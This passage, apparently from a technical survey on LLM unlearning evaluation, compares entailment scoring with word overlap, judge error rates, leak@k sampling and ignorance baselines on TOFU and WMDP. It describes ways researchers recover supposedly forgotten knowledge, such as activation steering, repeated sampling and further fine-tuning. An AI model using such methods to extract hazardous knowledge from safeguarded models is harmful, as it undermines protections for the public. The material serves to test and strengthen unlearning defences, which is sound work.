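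Yao and Barbosa used GPT-3.5 to first rewrite the question and each answer as one statement, such as "The TV show The Curse of Oak Island is filmed on Oak Island", and then test whether the answer's statement entails the reference's and whether the reference's entails the answer's. An answer that entails the reference gives at least as much information, while an answer that the reference entails is more general. They accepted both kinds as correct. They also tried giving partial marks based on how many reasoning steps separate the two statements.

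To check the method, they compared its verdicts with those of human markers on five systems' answers to factual questions from Natural Questions. With GPT-3.5, the method agreed with the markers on 88.1% to 92.5% of answers, depending on the system, while a second human marker agreed on 95.5% to 96.8%. A version that used a DeBERTa classifier for entailment and Llama-2-7B for the rewriting agreed on only 82.0% to 88.5%, and simple word matching did better than this version on two of the five systems. Unlearning researchers adopted something closer to the DeBERTa version, usually without the rewriting, so the good results with GPT-3.5 are little evidence of how reliable their scores are.

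Entailment scoring came into unlearning research through work on privacy. In *Learning to Refuse*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected 20 questions on each of 2,492 people with Wikipedia pages. They used the DeBERTa classifier to find 466 people whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered questions about accurately, then measured how far accuracy fell when they trained the model to protect information about some of them. They counted answers labelled "entailment" or "neutral" as correct and only "contradiction" as wrong, reasoning that a partly right answer that doesn't conflict with the reference is labelled neutral.

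Under this rule, vague answers can count as correct. "She had an interesting career" contradicts hardly any reference, so a model could appear to know people even if it can say nothing specific about them. A refusal such as "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about this person" contradicts no biography, so it should also count as correct. Yet the refusal-trained model's accuracy on protected people fell by about 94%, so either the classifier wrongly labelled most of the refusals as contradictions or the researchers handled refusals separately.

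Yuan and colleagues took over the classifier but counted only "entailment". They used the score to catch factual errors that word overlap misses.

### What word overlap misses

Unlearning studies commonly measure word overlap by a version of ROUGE called ROUGE-L recall. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the reference:

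$$\text{ROUGE-L recall}=\frac{\text{LCS}(g,y)}{|y|}$$

LCS is the longest common subsequence, $g$ is the model's answer and $y$ is the reference. For example, the reference might be the eleven-word sentence "Worker bees feed the queen larva royal jelly throughout its growth."

| Model's answer | Words in common, in order | ROUGE-L recall | Expected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Worker bees feed the queen larva beeswax throughout its growth." | 9 of 11 | 0.82 | contradiction |
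| "From hatching until she pupates, the future queen gets nothing but royal jelly from her nurses." | 4 of 11 | 0.36 | entailment |

The false answer scores more than twice as high as the true one on word overlap. The same thing happens in practice. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an invented author who writes historical fiction. A model's answer that she writes fantasy got a ROUGE score of 0.8 but an entailment score of zero.

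Part of the overlap comes from the question, because reference answers usually repeat its words and so do fluent replies, whether right or wrong. Yuan and colleagues measured an average ROUGE of 0.41 on TOFU's forget set for a model that had not been trained on the authors it covers. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) found almost the same figure, 0.40, in *R-TOFU*, a version of TOFU for models that write out their reasoning, before they trained their model on the authors. A ROUGE score of 0.4 after unlearning is therefore not evidence that the model still knows the answers.

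Word overlap works when the reference answer contains only the fact. Reisizadeh and colleagues kept ROUGE for the news questions in MUSE, whose reference answers are keywords such as the number of a bus route. Overlap gives partial credit for such answers, whereas an entailment verdict is binary.

### Hard cases

The examples below are invented. In the first row, the question is what bees use to seal gaps in the hive. In the other rows, it is what worker bees feed a queen larva, and the reference is "Worker bees feed a queen larva royal jelly." The expected label is the one a careful human reader would give.

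| Case | Model's answer | Expected label | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-word reference: "Propolis" | "Bees seal gaps with propolis." | entailment | A single noun claims nothing, so the label may be neutral |
| Answer that needs its question | "Royal jelly." | entailment, given the question | Without the question, the label may be neutral |
| Hedge | "It might be royal jelly, but I'm not certain." | neutral | The key words may produce entailment |
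| Partly right answer | "A milky secretion from the workers' glands." | neutral | The label hides partial knowledge |
| Several options | "Pollen, royal jelly or propolis." | neutral | The correct item may produce entailment |
| Negation | "Worker bees do not feed a queen larva royal jelly." | contradiction | Nearly all the words match, so the label may be entailment |
| Specialist vocabulary | "Nurses provision it with hypopharyngeal and mandibular gland secretions." | entailment | The classifier may not connect this with royal jelly |
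| Correct answer, then nonsense | "Worker bees feed a queen larva royal jelly. Hive hive hive hive." | entailment | The repeated words may change the label |

Combining the question and answer into a full statement, as Yao and Barbosa did, fixes both the one-word reference and the answer that needs its question. Once "Royal jelly" has become "Worker bees feed a queen larva royal jelly", the classifier has two full statements to compare. However, rewriting adds a new source of error. A language model asked to combine the question with "I don't know" has no statement to produce, and it might supply the correct answer instead. The tester should therefore leave refusals as they are.

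Hedges, partly right answers and lists are harder to score, because "neutral" can be the correct label for an answer that still reveals information. A model that names royal jelly as one of three possibilities gets the same label whether or not it was shown the options. Its answer narrows the search considerably if the options were hidden, but it may only be repeating the prompt if they were shown.

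Specialist vocabulary matters most for WMDP, since a small classifier may lack the background that biologists use to see that two descriptions mean the same thing. Missing such a match lowers the score and makes unlearning look more successful than it was. Yao and Barbosa tested their method mainly on factual questions with short answers and doubted that it would carry over directly to complex ones. Reisizadeh and colleagues decided against using entailment for WMDP because they considered the answers open-ended, specialised and often reliant on reasoning.

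Yuan and colleagues noticed that the DeBERTa classifier has trouble with strings of meaningless characters, so they set the verdict to "not entailed" whenever ROUGE was below 0.1. This removes pure gibberish but doesn't help when a correct sentence is followed by repetition. One model in their tests placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, France, and then wrote "work" over and over. The rule can also reject correct answers that use different words from the reference. If the reference has eleven words, any answer that shares no more than one of them fails.

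### Different failures with the same score

A model that writes gibberish, a model that refuses and a model that confidently gives a wrong answer can all have an entailment score of zero. Yuan and colleagues report results for two such models, both trained to forget 5% of the fictitious authors in TOFU. One, trained with gradient ascent, mostly repeated the same few tokens, even on questions it should still have answered. The other, trained to say "I don't know", gave that reply to almost every question. On the forget set, neither model wrote any answer that entailed the reference.

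Yuan and colleagues also gave each model the correct answers and recorded the average probability it assigned to the tokens in those answers. The average was zero to four decimal places for the gradient-ascent model and 0.60 for the refusing model. Some of that 0.60 comes from easily predicted words, such as those repeated from the question. But the two models are clearly in different states, and the entailment score does not capture the difference.

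A confident wrong answer can also have practical consequences. When asked for the name of an invented author from Kuwait, one of the NPO models in the same study gave a different, plausible name. A false answer may be as good as none for a developer removing hazardous knowledge, but when someone has asked to have their private data removed, the model may end up making false statements about them. Yuan and colleagues recommend avoiding such answers for that reason.

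Some researchers deal with gibberish by combining the entailment score with other measures, but the result depends heavily on how they combine them. Yuan and colleagues subtract the plain average of five leakage measures from 1. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a harmonic mean, which falls to almost zero if any one component does, and includes a measure of how varied the model's words are. Both groups used gradient ascent, combined with ordinary training on the retain set, to remove 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors. Yuan and colleagues gave the method a forgetting score of 93 out of 100, while Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues gave it 0.01. The groups trained their models separately, which may account for some of the gap, but the newer score penalises repetition, so it was bound to be much lower for a repetitive model.

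Reporting the entailment, neutral and contradiction labels separately would help a little, because confident wrong answers should mostly be labelled as contradictions, while refusals and gibberish should both be labelled as neutral. Someone still has to read the answers to tell refusals from gibberish.

### Errors by the judge

Every judge makes mistakes, and they matter most when the true score is low. Two numbers describe them. Sensitivity is the share of truly entailing answers that the judge labels correctly, and specificity is the share of all other answers that it correctly rejects. If $t$ is the true share of entailing answers, the reported score is

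$$\text{reported}=\text{sensitivity}\times t+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-t)$$

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%. These invented numbers aren't pessimistic, because the cheaper version of Yao and Barbosa's method disagreed with human markers on 12% to 18% of answers.

| True share | Reported score | Share of the "entailed" answers that are errors |
|---|---|---|
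| 0% | 3.0% | 100% |
| 2% | 4.6% | 63% |
| 10% | 11.2% | 24% |
| 50% | 44.0% | 3% |
| 90% | 76.8% | under 1% |

A model that reveals no hazardous knowledge still scores 3%. On the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, that would be about 38 answers, which a developer might mistake for remaining knowledge. The errors cancel out when the true share of answers that reveal hazardous knowledge is about 17%, and above that the score is too low. A true fall from 50% to zero would therefore show up as a fall from 44% to 3%, making unlearning look less effective than it was.

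If the tester knows both error rates, solving the equation for $t$ corrects the score:

$$t=\frac{\text{reported}-(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}=\frac{\text{reported}-0.03}{0.82}$$

The tester has to estimate the error rates from hand-marked answers. If the judge wrongly accepts 3 out of 100 wrong answers, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. With a sensitivity of 85%, a reported score of 6% would fit any true share of correct answers from zero to about 6.4%. One hundred marked answers are enough to confirm a large drop, but not to show that no hazardous knowledge remains.

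The judge's error rates also depend on the kind of answer. A judge may reject every "I don't know" but accept one in ten fluent wrong answers that repeat most of the reference. Its specificity would then be 100% for a model that refuses and 90% for one that makes up such answers, so the second would seem to have unlearned less even if neither knew anything. A fair comparison of unlearning methods needs hand-marked answers from each model.

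### LLM judges and answer matching

An LLM judge is a general language model that follows written marking instructions. In answer matching, it receives the question, the reference and the model's answer, and judges whether the answer agrees with the reference. Because it has the question, it can interpret "Royal jelly" as an answer on its own. A large model is also more likely to recognize the specialist terms for bee glands.

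Reisizadeh and colleagues scored answers on TOFU with both the DeBERTa classifier and GPT-4o-mini, which gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each answer conveyed the essential information in the reference. The two judges' results followed the same pattern across methods and sampling settings. The small classifier therefore seems good enough for comparing methods on simple questions with full-sentence references, although the two judges could be making the same mistakes.

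For WMDP, with the options hidden, they switched to a stronger model, o3-mini, and a different scale. An answer gets 3 if it explicitly supports the correct answer, 2 if it offers relevant knowledge without directly supporting it, and 1 if it is uninformative or unrelated. The middle grade can catch partial knowledge that a strict entailment test would miss, but it can also penalise a model for knowledge it was supposed to keep. For example, "Bee larvae need a diet rich in protein" is ordinary biology, but it might well get a 2 because it is relevant to the queen-larva question. The average score therefore measures something broader than the share of answers that reveal the fact.

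The prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. When Yao and Barbosa asked GPT-3.5 directly whether answers were right, with their best prompt, its verdicts matched those of human markers on 80.4% to 93.9% of answers. The same model did better on four of the five systems when it first rewrote the answers as statements and then tested entailment. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current model may not need the extra step. Anyone who uses an LLM judge should publish the prompt and the model version, since changing either can change the score.

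Some material is too long or too loosely organised for an NLI classifier. The models that Yoon and colleagues studied write out several reasoning steps before answering, and a supposedly forgotten fact can appear at any step. Yoon and colleagues kept the entailment score for the final answers but had GPT-4o rate the reasoning from 0, for complete forgetting, to 1, for full retention. A model might work out in its reasoning that the food is royal jelly and then reply that it doesn't know. The final answer would get an entailment score of zero, but a user who can read the reasoning would still learn the fact.

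NLI models have an advantage over word overlap in multilingual tests, because word overlap is useless when the answer and the reference are in different languages. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and scored the answers with xlm-roberta-large-xnli, an NLI model that covers those four languages and English. Native speakers checked its labels on 50 samples per language. That is enough to reveal a model that fails badly in one language, but even a model that made no errors in 50 samples could have a true error rate as high as about 6%. The samples also covered simple facts about invented authors rather than microbiology.

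Even a perfect judge can assess only the text the model writes. Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B about a set of authors in English, then trained it to refuse questions about some of them. The NLI score on those questions fell from 93% to about 3%. They then shifted the model's internal activations while it was answering, in a direction derived from other authors, and recovered more than half of the lost score in English. They tuned the strength of the shift on the same questions, so this is closer to a best case for an attacker than to a typical result. But they did no further training on the forgotten facts, and random shifts of the same size recovered much less. Much of the knowledge was therefore still in the model, even though the judge may have been right to reject nearly all of the answers after unlearning.

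### One answer or many

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so it shows only one of the model's possible answers. Real systems usually sample tokens according to their probabilities, so users who repeat a question can get different answers. Suppose the beekeeping model usually outputs "pollen" but has a 2% chance of outputting the correct answer, "royal jelly". A greedy test would never show the correct answer, but someone who asked 128 times would have a 92% chance of seeing it at least once.

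Reisizadeh and colleagues built their measure, leak@k, around this possibility. It is the expected score of the most revealing answer among $k$ attempts. With entailment as the underlying score, this is the chance that at least one of the $k$ answers entails the reference. They drew 200 answers to each question and estimated the chance from all of them:

$$\text{leak@}k=1-\binom{200-c}{k}\Big/\binom{200}{k}$$

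Here $c$ is the number of answers, out of the 200, that entail the reference. The fraction is the chance that a random selection of $k$ answers contains none of them. The final score is the average over all questions. Using all 200 answers gives a steadier estimate than drawing $k$ answers once and checking whether any leaks.

Reisizadeh and colleagues ran the test on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using the 400 TOFU questions about the 20 authors to be forgotten. The table shows results for sampling from the model's full probability distribution. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and RULE-GradDiff is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method.

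| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 32 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 |
| Never trained on the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |

Averaging over many samples would have hidden most of this. For NPO, 19% of the greedy answers entailed the reference, and the average over random samples was almost the same, at 20.5%, because two changes nearly cancelled out. On questions where the greedy answer did not entail the reference, 10.7% of the sampled answers did. On questions where it did, the share fell from 100% to 62.4%.

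How much extra attempts reveal also depends on the sampling settings. Top-p sampling restricts each draw to the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability. With a limit of 0.2, extra attempts revealed almost nothing more on TOFU, even at a high temperature, which flattens the probabilities. Raising the limit to 1 had a much larger effect. A company that controls how its model samples could therefore reduce this kind of leak, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can choose their own settings.

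RULE-GradDiff repeatedly samples answers from the model, uses a measure such as the entailment score to select those that reveal the targeted knowledge, and adds them to the forget set. Its near-zero results are impressive, but if training and testing use the same judge, the model may partly have learned to avoid what that judge detects. Testing with a different judge would give a more independent check.

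Repeated sampling also makes false alarms more likely. If a judge accepts 3% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, a model that always answers incorrectly has a 98% chance of at least one false alarm in 128 attempts. Real errors tend to cluster on particular questions, which lowers that figure, but even one wrongly accepted answer among the 200 puts that question's leak@128 at 128/200, or 64%. Before reporting a leak at high $k$, a tester should read the answers that caused it.

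How much a rare correct answer matters depends on what the developer wanted to remove. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that a single leak can be catastrophic. Their argument is most convincing for a private address or a copyrighted passage, where the harm may be done as soon as the text appears. But someone who gets 128 conflicting answers about what to feed a queen larva still has to work out which one is right. Repeated sampling is a real attack if they can easily check each answer; otherwise, one correct answer among many wrong ones is of little use.

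The model that had never trained on the 20 invented authors could only guess their genres, birthplaces and parents' occupations. The classifier still accepted at least one of the model's 128 attempts on 62% of the questions, because of lucky guesses or its own errors. NPO's 74.5% is only about 12 points above that baseline, and BLUR-NPO's 55.2% is below it.

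## What a model that never learned the material would score

An unlearned model's score means little unless we also know what a model with no knowledge of the subject would score on the same test. That baseline can be far from the 25% that researchers often assume for multiple choice, and from the zero that seems natural for written answers.

### Expected scores

For multiple choice, let $p_i$ be the chance that an ignorant model picks the right option on question $i$. Its expected accuracy is the average of these chances:

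$$E[\text{accuracy}]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i$$

The result is 25% only if the options give nothing away and the model has no general knowledge that rules any of them out.

If the tester shows the four options and asks for a written answer, a model that never learned the material will probably copy one of them. Without clues, it copies the right one a quarter of the time. The entailment score also depends on the judge's errors. With the hypothetical judge from the previous section (sensitivity 85%, specificity 97%), the score is 0.85 × 0.25 + 0.03 × 0.75, or 23.5%. It rises to 28.8% if the judge wrongly accepts a tenth of the copied wrong options, which could happen when the options share most of their words. Some models write only a letter, which the tester has to replace with the option's text because an NLI model can't compare "B" with "royal jelly".

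When the options are hidden, the model has no answer to copy. If asked what worker bees feed a queen larva, a model that knows nothing about bees might say honey or pollen, but would rarely guess royal jelly. Some questions are easier to guess, such as whether queen and worker larvae eat the same food throughout their growth, which the model would get right half the time.

| Test | Truly correct answers | Reported score |
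|---|---|---|
| Letter scoring, no clues in the options | 25% | 25% |
| Written answer, options shown, no clues | 25% | 23.5% |
| Written answer, options hidden, no lucky guesses | 0% | 3.0% |
| Written answer, options hidden, one lucky guess in 20 | 5% | 7.1% |

Real scores can be higher than this. The model that had never trained on TOFU's 20 invented authors scored 16.9% for a single answer. Technical questions should be harder to guess, but confirming that requires testing a model that never learned the material.

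### Models trained without the biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on text with most of the hazardous biology removed. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more scientific and instructional text. Their computing contract cost $476,000.

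The filters used a list of 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model extracted from the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the last. The weak filter applied the same rule in the main stage, but in the last stage a classifier checked the flagged documents and restored many of them. The list includes ordinary laboratory terms such as "in situ hybridisation", so the filtered models probably missed a good deal of harmless biology too.

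The WMDP biology questions contain many clues to their answers. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the options without the questions, and the models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. All three were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.8%. If their successes had been unrelated, all three would have been right on only about 179. The clues must therefore be concentrated in particular questions, unless the models had seen the test. The highest-scoring model, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported knowledge cutoff before WMDP's release.

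O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust test. They also made a version that hides the options, using 1,076 questions that still make sense without them. The tester ranks the texts of the four options by the probability per token that the model assigns them, so the model doesn't write an answer and chance is still 25%.

| Questions | Number | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
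|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, options shown | 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Answerable from the options alone | 405 | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| Remaining questions | 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Options hidden, texts ranked | 1,076 | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

(The strong filter's scores on the two parts imply 39.3% overall rather than the reported 39.9%. The difference is too small to matter here.)

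A model that had read almost none of the relevant literature still got about 40% on the full test. Filtering left general abilities intact. The MMLU score was 44.9% without filtering, 44.8% after weak filtering and 43.2% after strong filtering. Unfamiliarity with multiple choice doesn't explain the lower WMDP score after filtering either. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, both gained about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed the same.

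Even on those 868 questions, the filtered models scored well above the 22% to 28% that guessing would give about 95% of the time. They may have learned some of the material from documents that slipped through the filter, or worked it out from general biology. But the remaining questions still contain clues, because O'Brien and colleagues removed only the 405 that all three larger models got right without seeing the question. Subtracting those 405 from each larger model's total shows that, without seeing the questions, the three models were right on about 34%, 29% and 27% of the remaining 868. The highest of these is almost the same as the filtered models' score. A 6.9-billion-parameter model may be worse at using clues than one with 70 billion, so the filtered models could still have some real knowledge, but their score alone doesn't establish that.

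On the ranking test, which hides the options, the models trained with the strong and weak filters scored within the range expected from guessing, as did models trained with two other combinations of filters (25.2% and 25.7%). This is the clearest evidence that the filtering worked, but the ranking test misses some knowledge. Gemma-3 4B, another open model, scored 61.0% on the full test with the options shown, while the unfiltered model scored only 52.8%. On the ranking test, Gemma scored 36.2%, no better than the unfiltered model. A model could therefore fall to chance on the ranking test and still recognise some right answers when it sees them.

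### What a score of 25% implies

Suppose that a model knows none of the tested biology but gets all 405 guessable questions right from the options, and guesses blindly on the rest. Its accuracy would be

$$\frac{405+868/4}{1273}=\frac{622}{1273}\approx 48.9\%$$

This 49% illustrates the high end and is not a forecast, because the filtered models got only 49% to 57% of the 405 questions right. If they had guessed blindly on the other 868, their overall scores would have been 33% to 35%. They scored about 40% because they did better than chance on those questions too. The same shortcuts would inflate the scores of written answers if the options were shown. A model that copied the right option on all 405 questions and a random one on the rest would get an entailment score of about 43% from the invented judge.

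The 405 questions measure more than test-taking skill, since strong filtering lowered the model's score on them by 24 points, compared with 8.5 points on the others. Spotting the right option without the question probably takes some knowledge of biology, because the right option may be the only true statement about viruses or cells. Dropping these questions removes many of the clues, but also the part of the test on which the unfiltered and filtered models differed most.

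An unlearned model that scores 25% on the full test has therefore probably lost more than the hazardous knowledge. If it still got 49% of the 405 questions right, it would have to score just 14% on the other 868 to average 25% overall. That is far below guessing, so it would have to be avoiding correct answers. More likely, it has also lost the ability to use clues in biology questions. It may have stopped reading such questions properly, or may choose the same letter every time. A tester can check this by scoring the 405 questions separately. A result near 25% on them, together with a normal MMLU score, would suggest that the model can no longer handle biology questions but otherwise still works.

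The choice of floor also changes how much forgetting a tester reports. One way to express what is left is as a share of the gap between the original model and an ignorant one:

$$\text{share remaining}=\frac{\text{score after unlearning}-\text{ignorant score}}{\text{original score}-\text{ignorant score}}$$

Suppose the unfiltered model scored 30% after unlearning. If a model that never learned the material would score 25%, then 18% of the original advantage would remain. If the baseline is instead the strongly filtered model's 39.9%, the result is −77%, which means the unlearned model does much worse than a model that never learned the material. These figures apply only to this pair of models. A larger model would probably make better use of the clues, so its baseline could well be higher.

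O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can keep hazardous knowledge and still score lower than models that never learned it. They treated the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disturbs the activations on hazardous text. The treated model scored lower on the 868 questions than the filtered models, so a developer who chose the model with the lowest multiple-choice accuracy would have picked it. But when they trained it further on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection quickly failed, while the filtered models' scores didn't change.

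### What ignorance looks like in writing

O'Brien and colleagues tested the biology models' knowledge only by multiple choice and ranking, so there is no direct comparison for written answers. They have released the models, so others could hide the options, collect written answers and compute an entailment score. The models saw some instruction-following text late in training but weren't tuned as chatbots, so a tester would probably have to include sample questions and answers in the prompt to get usable replies.

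TOFU's reference model, which was trained only on the retained authors, still answers questions about the missing ones. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o check these answers for hallucinations. They counted a reply as a hallucination only if it answered the question directly and contradicted the reference answer, so admissions of ignorance didn't count. GPT-4o classified 74% of the answers as hallucinations. The average ROUGE of 0.41 in the previous section comes from the same model.

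One question was about the parents of an invented author, whose father was a civil engineer and whose mother had no job. In the reference model's answer, the father was a renowned makeup artist and the mother a dedicated research scientist. The answer has the right form, but both occupations are wrong. The other 26% of replies could include vague answers and admissions of ignorance as well as lucky guesses, so they weren't necessarily correct.

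This model therefore makes fluent false statements when it doesn't know the answer, so a model that only refuses or writes gibberish doesn't behave like one that never saw the material. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *SHRED*. When asked for a fictional author's date of birth, the retrained model gave a precise date that was wrong by 20 years. They consider this the natural way for an unlearned model to answer. Their own method, which lowers the probability of the least predictable words in the forget texts, also produced a model that made up a date.

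TOFU's reference model may hallucinate more than other models that never learned the material. Its last training consisted of thousands of questions about authors, each followed by a confident answer, and it may have learned to reply in that style. Hu and colleagues found that this training also damages what a model knows about the real world. Their retrained model credited the novel *Train to Pakistan* to the wrong writer, as did the model that had trained on all the authors. A language model trained more to admit uncertainty might say that it doesn't know a made-up person. A model that never learned hazardous biology would therefore not necessarily hallucinate on 74% of the questions.

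### Ignorance of the texts and ignorance of the subject

A model that never read the forget set may still know the subject from other sources. This hardly matters for TOFU, because its questions are about fictional authors who exist only in the benchmark. For WMDP it can determine what score to expect, and Hu and colleagues tried to measure how much of the test the supplied texts cover.

They searched the forget set for every word of at least seven letters in each correct answer, excluding very common words. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. They then read the first five cybersecurity matches, and four were accidental. In one, "special" had matched "specially" in a passage about something else, and in another the matching word was part of a web address. The remaining passage taught something that would help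 with the answer, but it covered a related case rather than the one in the question.

From this they estimate that the forget set teaches the answers to roughly 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. The sample is far too small to support such a narrow range. Finding one useful match out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%, so the forget set could teach the answers to almost none of the questions or as many as a third. They didn't read any of the biology matches, so some of the 92.9% may be accidental as well. But O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology forget set includes papers the question writers worked from.

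Keyword matching can also miss real overlap. In the beekeeping example, the answer "royal jelly" has no word of seven letters, so the search would find nothing even if the forget set were full of articles about it. The search would also miss an answer that the texts explain in different words. Hu and colleagues call 46.1% an upper bound on what the forget set could teach, but that is true only if such cases are rare.

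Still, if they are even roughly right, a model that had never read the cybersecurity forget set would score only a few points lower on the test than one that had. Their own method, which targets details in those texts, lowered cybersecurity accuracy by about three to five points at settings that did little harm to general ability. They conclude that WMDP's cybersecurity questions measure ability in the field rather than memory of particular documents. A large drop after unlearning could then mean that the method removed knowledge well beyond its forget set, as WMDP's designers wanted, or that it disrupted the model's handling of anything to do with computers.

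O'Brien and colleagues removed any document with enough specialist biology terms, whether or not it belonged to the forget set, so the filtered models are ignorant of the wider subject too. They filtered only for biology, so the models' 40% can't serve as the score of a model that never learned cybersecurity or chemistry.

### Testing the scores on known cases

Researchers can also test a metric on two models, one known to have the knowledge and one known to lack it. If both get nearly the same score, the metric can't show whether unlearning worked. OpenUnlearning, a framework by Dorna and colleagues (2025), supplies standard versions of many unlearning methods and shared evaluations for TOFU and MUSE. Hu and colleagues used it for their experiments and adapted two more benchmarks to it. One of these, Hubble, includes a model trained without the forget set, as TOFU and MUSE do. The first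 two rows below come from MUSE and the last two from Hubble.

| Test | Model that saw the texts | Model trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing BBC news articles (word overlap) | 0.584 | 0.208 |
| Questions on the Harry Potter books (probability of the answer) | 0.594 | 0.289 |
| Continuing texts about people and other entities (word overlap) | 1.000 | 0.119 |
| Continuing passages from Gutenberg books (word overlap) | 0.197 | 0.169 |

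None of the models in the last column scores zero, so an unlearned model that does is scoring lower than ignorance alone would explain. The test in the last row is useless for the books, because training on them raises the score by less than 0.03, and any difference between unlearning methods on that scale could easily be noise. The same measure separates the models almost perfectly on the texts about entities, so a metric needs to be checked on each forget set.

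O'Brien and colleagues' models allow a similar check on multiple choice. Strong filtering lowered accuracy by 12.9 points on the full test, 8.5 on the 868 questions and 11.9 on the ranking test, so all three can be used to distinguish the two models. The ranking test has the advantage that a tester can interpret it without a filtered model, because a model that never learned the material scores close to a known value, 25%. Nobody has run the entailment score on this pair of models, and evidence from TOFU that a written-answer metric works would not establish whether it works on technical biology.

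Tests of attacks on unlearned models also need a comparison with a model that never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues cite Feng and colleagues (2025) on the difficulty of evaluating unlearning, and two of their own experiments produced higher scores that probably didn't reflect more knowledge. In one, they searched for changes to the model's internal activations that made it answer 32 practice questions correctly. These changes were surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but didn't help on the ranking test, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions in general. In the other, they added biology papers with deliberately false facts to the last stage of training, and the filtered models' scores often went up. False statements shouldn't teach correct answers, unless the altered papers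 still contained some true ones, so the extra practice with biological language may have helped the models exploit clues.

Hu and colleagues made this comparison for further training on the forgotten subject, using a TOFU model retrained without the forgotten authors. They trained this model and each unlearned model on the same 40 of the 400 forgotten questions and measured the rise in the probability of the correct answers. The rise was 0.05 for the retrained model, 0.15 for their own method, 0.47 for NPO and 0.67 for RMU. The further training can account for 0.05, and most of the rest must come from knowledge that unlearning had left in the weights.

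O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens from the WMDP biology forget set over 10,000 steps, and these models remained more resistant to this training than models treated with circuit breaking. When given passages that contained the answers, the filtered models answered well, but the models with circuit breaking often couldn't. A model that merely lacks a fact can use it when a passage supplies it, so failure on this open-book test points to damage or suppression rather than missing knowledge.

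## How the two scores disagree across twelve unlearning methods

In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested twelve unlearned models on the WMDP biology questions, using both multiple-choice accuracy and entailment scoring. They report that researchers had already tested seven of the twelve methods on WMDP, always measuring forgetting by multiple choice. WSDM 2027 has accepted a revised version of the paper.

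They conclude that multiple choice often overstates the success of unlearning and misses damage to the model's writing. Their results are good evidence of the damage, but it is less clear whether they also reveal hazardous knowledge that multiple choice missed, because that depends on what the models' prompts contained.

### The twelve models

All twelve unlearned models started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open eight-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. The table groups them by what the unlearning training acts on.

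| Acts on | Method | What the training does |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | GradDiff | Gradient ascent on the forget set, ordinary training on the retain set |
| Predictions | NPO | A moderated gradient ascent that uses the original model for comparison |
| Predictions | SimNPO | NPO without the original model, adjusted for the length of the text |
| Predictions | NPO+SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) | NPO, with forgetting that should survive small changes to the weights |
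| Predictions | NPO+IRM (invariant risk minimization) | NPO, with forgetting that should survive later training on another task |
| Activations | RMU | Drives activations on forget texts towards a random vector |
| Activations | RR (representation rerouting) | Turns activations away from their original direction; also called circuit breaking |
| Activations | RMU+LAT (latent adversarial training) | RMU while an adversary disturbs the activations |
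| Activations | TAR (tampering attack resistance) | RMU with rehearsed attacks on the weights |
| Reply | ELM (erasing via language modeling) | Copies the predictions of a model told to act as a novice |
| Reply | DPO (direct preference optimization) | Marks a refusal as better than the true answer |
| Reply | IDK+AP (answer preservation) | Trains refusals on the forget set and normal answers on the retain set |

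The forget set was plain text on biosecurity, and the retain set came from Wikitext. For the methods that Fan and colleagues tuned themselves, they ran 125 training steps with a batch size of four, so each model was trained on at most 500 forget texts. They searched over learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and over values of λ, the weight of the retain loss, from 1 to 5. Because any such search trades forgetting against utility, a method's place in the results partly reflects the settings they chose. They took the settings for the remaining methods from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which applied eight unlearning methods to the same base model.

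They also tested utility in both formats. The multiple-choice tests were MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MathQA (mathematical word problems). For written answers, they used GSM8K (primary-school word problems) and IFEval, which checks whether a reply follows explicit instructions on things like length and format.

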